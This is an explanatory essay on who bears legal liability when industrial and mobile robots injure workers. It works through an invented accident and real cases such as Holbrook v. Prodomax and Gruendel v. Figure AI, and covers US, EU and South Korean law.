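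In this invented accident, each party relied on something that the update changed. The integrator had painted the bay's outline on the floor but left the bay open on the robot's map, because the robot never left the aisle under the old version. The foundry had read the release note but had not run any tests. A regulator, an insurer and a civil court would ask different questions about these facts and could well blame different parties.

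### Penalties on the employer

If the foundry were in the United States, OSHA would look mainly at the foundry. The agency would have to show that the foundry exposed workers to a serious hazard and either knew about it or could have found out with reasonable care. The release note and any report from that week that the robot had swerved out of the aisle would both matter.

The foundry could reply that nobody had reason to expect a robot in the bay. That defence fails if a worker had reported a swerve on the Wednesday. The foundry might also blame the maintenance worker. To succeed, it would need to show that it had a rule against what he did, taught the rule, checked for violations and enforced it.

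In 2025 the maximum federal penalty was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a willful or repeated one. Totals in the millions, like the one OSHA proposed for Ajin USA, add up penalties for dozens of violations. The fine for a single robot accident can be very small. After a robot killed Wanda Holbrook at a Michigan car-parts plant in 2015, her employer was fined $7,000, according to Khoury's *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker*. Fines go to the government, so an injured worker has to seek compensation elsewhere.

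### Workers' compensation and the bar on suing the employer

Workers' compensation is insurance that pays for work injuries regardless of who was at fault. The maintenance worker would only have to show that he was injured in the course of his job. In Michigan he would receive medical care and 80% of his after-tax wage, up to a maximum, but nothing for pain. If he normally took home $900 a week and missed 26 weeks, he would get $18,720 and lose $4,680 in pay.

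In return, he loses the right to sue his employer. Michigan's law makes compensation the "exclusive remedy" against an employer, and other US states have similar rules. Michigan's exception covers only employers that intended the injury, including those that knew an injury was certain to happen and disregarded it. Ignoring a release note falls far short of that standard. The rule also protects co-workers, so he generally couldn't sue the supervisor either.

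This arrangement pays workers quickly in simple cases, without a long dispute about software. But it means the employer, which controls staffing, training and the maintenance schedule, often faces no lawsuit over them. A badly injured worker who needs more money has to sue someone else, usually the manufacturer or the integrator. If the worker wins, the compensation insurer can normally recover its payments from the award.

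European countries differ on this. German law also blocks most injury claims against employers, while an English worker can sue an employer for negligence.

### How Wanda Holbrook died

Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia, which made trailer hitches for Ford pickup trucks. Flex-N-Gate, an affiliate of Ventra, bought the robots from FANUC and hired a Canadian integrator, Prodomax, to build them into assembly lines. These were conventional robots that ran a written program.

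Her line had six zones, separated by retractable walls. To enter a zone, a technician pressed a button outside its door. The robots in that zone stopped and its walls rose, while the other zones kept running. The technician then put a lock on the open door so that it couldn't close.

*Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), from the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan, describes the most likely course of events on 7 July 2015. A robot in zone 150 reached over a lowered wall into zone 140 to collect a welded hitch. The hitch was misaligned, so the robot couldn't pull it out and stopped with its arm across the wall. Holbrook entered zone 150 and then needed to guide the robot from zone 140 with its teach pendant. She should have gone out and requested entry at the other door. Instead she climbed over the wall, which was only 37 inches higher than a platform in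 front of it.

The wall would normally have risen when the technician shut down zone 150, but the stuck arm she was there to fix was blocking it.

Because nobody had requested entry to zone 140, it still had power and the wall on its far side stayed down. After Holbrook moved the stuck arm, the sensors apparently registered the fixture as empty, although it still held a hitch. A shift of four millimetres was enough to cause this. A robot from zone 130 brought in the next hitch and crushed her head. Within hours, somebody reprogrammed the line so that opening any door stopped all the zones.

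### The Holbrook litigation

Ventra paid no-fault insurance compensation to her husband, William, until April 2016. It could still dispute her conduct, and it then argued that she had been acting outside the scope of her employment when she died. William complained to the state compensation agency, and Ventra settled for $125,000, according to the earlier opinion in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, which the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan issued in November 2020.

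In March 2017 he sued the companies that had supplied or installed the equipment, but not Ventra. According to the complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, a robot from section 130 took her "by surprise". 12News reported that his lawyer was still investigating and that the plant had not let the lawyer in to inspect the area. Injured people often have to decide whom to sue before they can see the machine.

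Some defendants turned out to have little connection with the accident. After an informal inspection that the parties had agreed on, an engineer from one robot maker swore that none of its robots were near the site. Butler Snow's *It Wasn't Me* (2019) describes how the company used this statement to seek an early exit from the case. In August 2019 the judge released a robot maker because none of its machines were involved, according to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*. Both FANUC companies left the case by agreement in June 2021.

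Flex-N-Gate tried to use the compensation rule, arguing that it wasn't responsible for what Ventra's staff did if the two companies were separate, and that the settlement had already closed the matter if they were one company. In November 2020 Judge Hala Jarbou refused to dismiss the claims on this ground, because William Holbrook had found evidence that Flex-N-Gate's own employees helped test and install the equipment.

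In September 2021 the judge ruled that the line's control program was a product, or at least part of the design of one, because the robots could not have worked as a line without it. William Holbrook had said it wasn't a product because he wanted to sue for ordinary negligence. He argued that the program should always have stopped every zone when one door opened. Because of the ruling, Michigan's product liability law replaced the negligence claim. That law caps damages for losses such as pain and grief, unless the defendant was grossly negligent. Both sides by then agreed that Flex-N-Gate was neither a manufacturer nor a seller, so it dropped out of the case as well.

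Prodomax, the remaining defendant, argued that Holbrook had misused the line by climbing the wall. Her husband did not dispute the misuse. But under Michigan law a manufacturer can still be liable for misuse that it could reasonably have foreseen, and Prodomax's engineering manager had testified that the walls were meant to stop people from crossing between zones. The judge concluded that the company had foreseen exactly what she did, even though nobody had reported wall-climbing before.

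The ruling's test covers misuse that a company should have foreseen as well as misuse it did foresee, so a company isn't penalized for considering a danger. An integrator gains no legal advantage by leaving wall-climbing out of its risk assessment.

The judge did not decide whether the line was defective, and said it might have been as safe as anyone could reasonably expect. The quick reprogramming suggests that a safer design was feasible. However, US federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that the original design was defective, partly because companies might otherwise put off repairs. No verdict or settlement involving Prodomax is widely known.

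Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) suggests that the decision in Holbrook to treat software as a product may be an outlier, since courts have mostly found that it is not one. Treating software as a product helped the defendants in that case.

### The suit against Tesla and FANUC

Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, sued Tesla and FANUC America on 19 September 2025. He is seeking $51 million, according to Plant Services' *Tesla targeted by $51 million lawsuit* (2025). He says he was helping an engineer take apart a FANUC robot when its arm knocked him out.

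According to the complaint, quoted by Manufacturing Dive, the engineer was removing a motor at the robot's base when the arm "suddenly and without warning released with great force". Tesla had allegedly moved the robot to an area not meant for such equipment. Hinterdobler also alleges that Tesla changed its rigging and safety rules for that robot after the accident and has refused to give him video of it. He puts his medical bills so far at $1 million, The Independent reports.

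If the account is right, this looks more like a release of stored energy during servicing than a fault in the robot's control system. FANUC could argue that removing a motor without supporting the arm is misuse. Hinterdobler has anticipated this by alleging that the workers handled the robot in a reasonably foreseeable way. The same issue kept Prodomax in the Holbrook case. Tesla's obvious defence is workers' compensation. If Tesla employed Hinterdobler, then whatever the video shows, he would need to fit one of California's narrow exceptions.

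Press reports cover the filing of the suit but no ruling, trial or settlement. The allegations are still one side's account.

### Claims over the mobile robot

In the invented accident, the maintenance worker could sue the manufacturer and the integrator. Both would probably try to blame the supervisor or the worker. The table shows possible arguments under rules like Michigan's.

| Party | What somebody must show | Evidence that decides it | Main defence |
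|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The update made the robot unreasonably dangerous, and a practical safer design existed | Tests of both versions in a blocked aisle, and reports from other sites | Driving around obstacles is useful, and the map should have closed the bay |
| Integrator | Leaving the bay open on the map created a foreseeable danger | The risk assessment, the map and the contract | The bay was safe with the version it installed, and nobody told it about the update |
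| Supervisor | A reasonable supervisor would have stopped the robot in time | The alarm log and earlier response times | Fourteen seconds was too short, and the foundry set the workload |
| Maintenance worker | His own carelessness contributed | The lockout procedure, training records and floor markings | The procedure covered only the press, and no robot had ever used the bay |

The manufacturer seems most exposed to liability. It changed how the robot responds to a blocked aisle and described the change too vaguely for anyone to see the danger. Its position would be much stronger if it had stated in the release note that the robot might now leave the aisle and had told customers to check their maps.

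The worker can't sue the foundry, but the foundry's share of the fault would still reduce the damages the worker can collect. Michigan lets a jury assign fault to an employer that is immune from suit, and each defendant normally pays only its own share. Suppose the jury values the injury at $1 million and assigns 40% of the fault to the foundry, 35% to the manufacturer and 25% to the integrator. The worker can collect $600,000 from the manufacturer and integrator, part of which goes back to the compensation insurer, but can't collect damages for the foundry's $400,000 share.

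### The new European rules on defective products

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, would treat the same accident very differently. It applies through national law to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Robots sold earlier stay under the 1985 directive, so many claims will follow the old rules for years, even if the injury is recent. Courts may have to decide whether a major update brings an older robot under the new rules.

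Liability under the Directive is strict, so the worker must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may reasonably expect or that the law requires. The court must consider reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of the product's ability, if any, to keep learning after sale.

Software counts as a product, including AI systems and software provided online. Free and open-source software does not count if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a separate company trained the model that steers the robot, the worker could sue that company as well as the robot's manufacturer.

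The manufacturer remains responsible for updates as long as it controls them. Normally a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It can't use this defence if the defect came from its own update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. As under the Machinery Regulation, the foundry would count as a manufacturer if it had substantially modified the robot outside the original manufacturer's control.

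Once the worker has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets, and can require it in an understandable form. This partly makes up for the Machinery Regulation, which gives the worker no right to see the logs it requires, but the manufacturer can't disclose images that nobody saved.

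The Directive then makes three presumptions of defect available, all of which the manufacturer may rebut:

- **Withheld evidence.** The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose what the court ordered.
- **Broken safety rules.** It does the same if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. A scanner that can't detect a kneeling person's leg might breach the rules on detecting people.
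- **Obvious malfunction.** A robot that accelerates into a wall in normal use would probably qualify. One that drives smoothly around a pallet probably wouldn't.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, or its causal link to the injury, once the worker shows that it is likely. This could matter a lot for learned policies, because an expert who can't explain why the model selected the bay could still show that it does so in eight of ten repeated tests.

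A manufacturer may argue in its defence that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. It would be hard to use here because engineers could have discovered the detour by running a test with one pallet and an empty bay, even though nobody could have found it by reading the model's parameters.

If both the robot and the integrator's installation were defective, each company could be liable for the whole loss. The foundry's mistakes would not reduce what the worker can collect from either company. The companies could try to recover a share from the foundry under national law, but the worker wouldn't have to wait for the result. A court may reduce the award under the Directive if the worker was at fault.

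The EU's Product Liability Directive doesn't let anyone sue a foundry merely for using a robot badly. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims over AI but withdrew it in 2025, so such claims still depend on each country's law.

### Criminal liability for executives in South Korea

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since January 2022, requires the people who run a company to set up a safety system, give it staff and money, and check that it works. If they neglect this and someone dies as a result, the Act as passed makes them liable to at least one year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won, roughly $700,000. The company can be fined up to 5 billion won. Since January 2024 the Act has covered businesses with as few as five employees.

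The invented accident would not qualify, because it injured only one man and a non-fatal accident counts only if at least two people need six months or more of treatment. If the robot had killed him, prosecutors would ask whether the head of the foundry had set up a procedure for finding new hazards, including those from software updates, and had checked that staff followed it. The court would decide the case on minutes, budgets and inspection records rather than on the alarm log. The defence would argue that the safety management system was sound but somebody lower down did not follow it, or that a better system would not have prevented the death.

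The Act also protects contractors' workers when the company controls the site. This matters for robots, since the men who died at the vegetable-packing plant and the food plant both worked for outside firms. In April 2023 a court sentenced the chief executive of Korea Steel to a year in prison after a heavy plate killed a subcontractor's worker, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence that December. He was the first chief executive to go to prison under the Act.

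Korean business groups object that the duties are vague and the penalties severe, especially for small firms without safety staff. They have a point about vagueness, because the Act doesn't specify how thoroughly an employer must test an update. But the Act covers decisions about money and staffing, which compensation claims usually don't. Prosecutors can still charge a supervisor with professional negligence under ordinary criminal law.

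### Blame that falls on the nearest person

The foundry might well conclude in its first incident report that the supervisor failed to respond to an alarm. This is true, and it is less damaging to the foundry than admitting that it ran an untested update.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this pattern a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of Elish's cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A lamp went out when a valve was commanded to close, even if the valve stayed open, and much of the early blame still fell on the operators who had trusted the lamp.

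According to the alarm log, the robot hit the worker 14 seconds after the alarm. A supervisor who needs half a minute to respond would have been too late even with nothing else to do, so blaming this supervisor is a clear case of what Elish described. If the impact had come two minutes after the alarm, the supervisor's choice of which alarm to open first would deserve more scrutiny, although the foundry had decided how many robots one person watched.

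Operators can also be at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona while the safety driver was streaming a television show on a phone. US accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver, the only one to face a criminal charge, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

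Maintenance workers can be in the same position as operators. Holbrook skipped the procedure, and her employer used her conduct to stop paying compensation, while the integrator used it as a defence. But the wall was low enough to climb, and the program kept the neighbouring robots running.

### Whether learning machines leave a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there may be nobody to blame for what a learning machine does. On his view, people are responsible for a machine's actions only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing how it will behave. A learning machine acts on rules that its makers didn't write and often can't read, so neither they nor its operators can predict what it will do, and holding them responsible would then be unjust. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines,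 which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

The mobile robot seems to fit. No engineer chose the route through the bay, and nobody could have found it by reading the model.

Critics dispute how much control responsibility requires. A dog's owner who leaves the gate open is responsible if the dog bites a visitor, even though the owner couldn't predict which visitor it would bite. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that a responsibility gap would result from how people choose to design and use such machines, not from the technology alone. Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that there is a special gap, because people already have several ways of holding each other responsible, including demanding an explanation and a change of conduct.

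The critics are right about this accident. The manufacturer knew it had changed how the robot responds to obstacles, so it could have tested the change and described it properly, even though it couldn't predict Monday's detour. The integrator could have closed the bay on the map, which would have kept the robot out whatever the model had learned. The foundry could have run the robot past a pallet before anyone worked nearby. People can sometimes control a machine without predicting its movements, for example by putting up a fence.

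Matthias's argument is harder to dismiss if the manufacturer tested thousands of blocked aisles, the integrator closed the bay, the foundry ran its own trial, and the worker was still injured by a failure that none of them could reasonably have anticipated. Critics can say that the companies accepted the risk when they chose to use a learned policy, but responsibility for taking a reasonable risk is a much weaker charge than blame for a crushed leg. People may still want to punish somebody even if nobody deserves it, a mismatch that John Danaher named the "retribution gap" in 2016.

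An injured worker can be compensated even if no one establishes who was to blame. Workers' compensation does not require blame, and strict product liability requires only a defect. In the Michigan example, the $400,000 goes uncollected because of the employer's immunity, and the same would happen with a conventional robot that doesn't use machine learning.

In practice, the more common problem is probably that several parties each have a small share of the responsibility and can blame one another. Version records and written duties help because they show who knew about a change and who was supposed to test it.

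### Gruendel v. Figure AI

A company's safety staff are often the first to foresee an injury. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He says that Figure fired him for warning about its robots. Investors had valued the company at $39 billion two months before the lawsuit (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025).

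Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* sets out Gruendel's allegations. He says he found no formal safety procedures, risk assessments or incident reporting when he arrived. The chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer approved his safety plan but told him they disliked written product requirements. Investors later saw a fuller safety plan. The company then cut that plan back, and Gruendel warned that this could look fraudulent.

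In July 2025 he ran impact tests on the Figure 02, the model that worked at BMW's South Carolina plant. The robot allegedly produced 20 times the force that causes pain and, by his calculation, more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. He told Adcock that the robot could cause severe permanent injury and got no answer. He also says a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. He alleges that the company largely abandoned work on an emergency stop and dropped a safety feature because somebody disliked how it looked.

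Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls his claims falsehoods that it will discredit in court. According to the complaint, he had received a $10,000 raise and written praise the day after the impact tests. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) recounts that on 2 September the company told him his job was ending because of a "change in direction". If Figure gave both reasons, it will have to reconcile them. But a raise in July doesn't rule out a real dispute about his work in August. No court ruling on the merits is widely known.

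California law gives Gruendel some help. If an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected complaint about working conditions, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to offer a lawful reason. His July and August warnings fall within that period. Federal workplace-safety law is much weaker, since it gives a worker only 30 days to complain to OSHA and no right to sue the employer directly. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports a similar suit outside robotics, by a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company.

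Even a strong retaliation law applies only after the dismissal. The engineer can be compensated, but the robot may still lack an emergency stop and other employees may still be working within its reach. An employer that buys humanoids could ask for a contract that includes the manufacturer's impact-test results and direct access to its safety staff.

Written warnings also affect later injury claims. Suppose an engineer at the mobile robot's manufacturer had warned a manager by email that the new version would drive through repair bays, and the manager released it anyway. In Michigan, the email could help prove gross negligence, which removes the cap on damages. A company worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to discourage such emails, even though they are its best chance to fix the robot before anyone is hurt.
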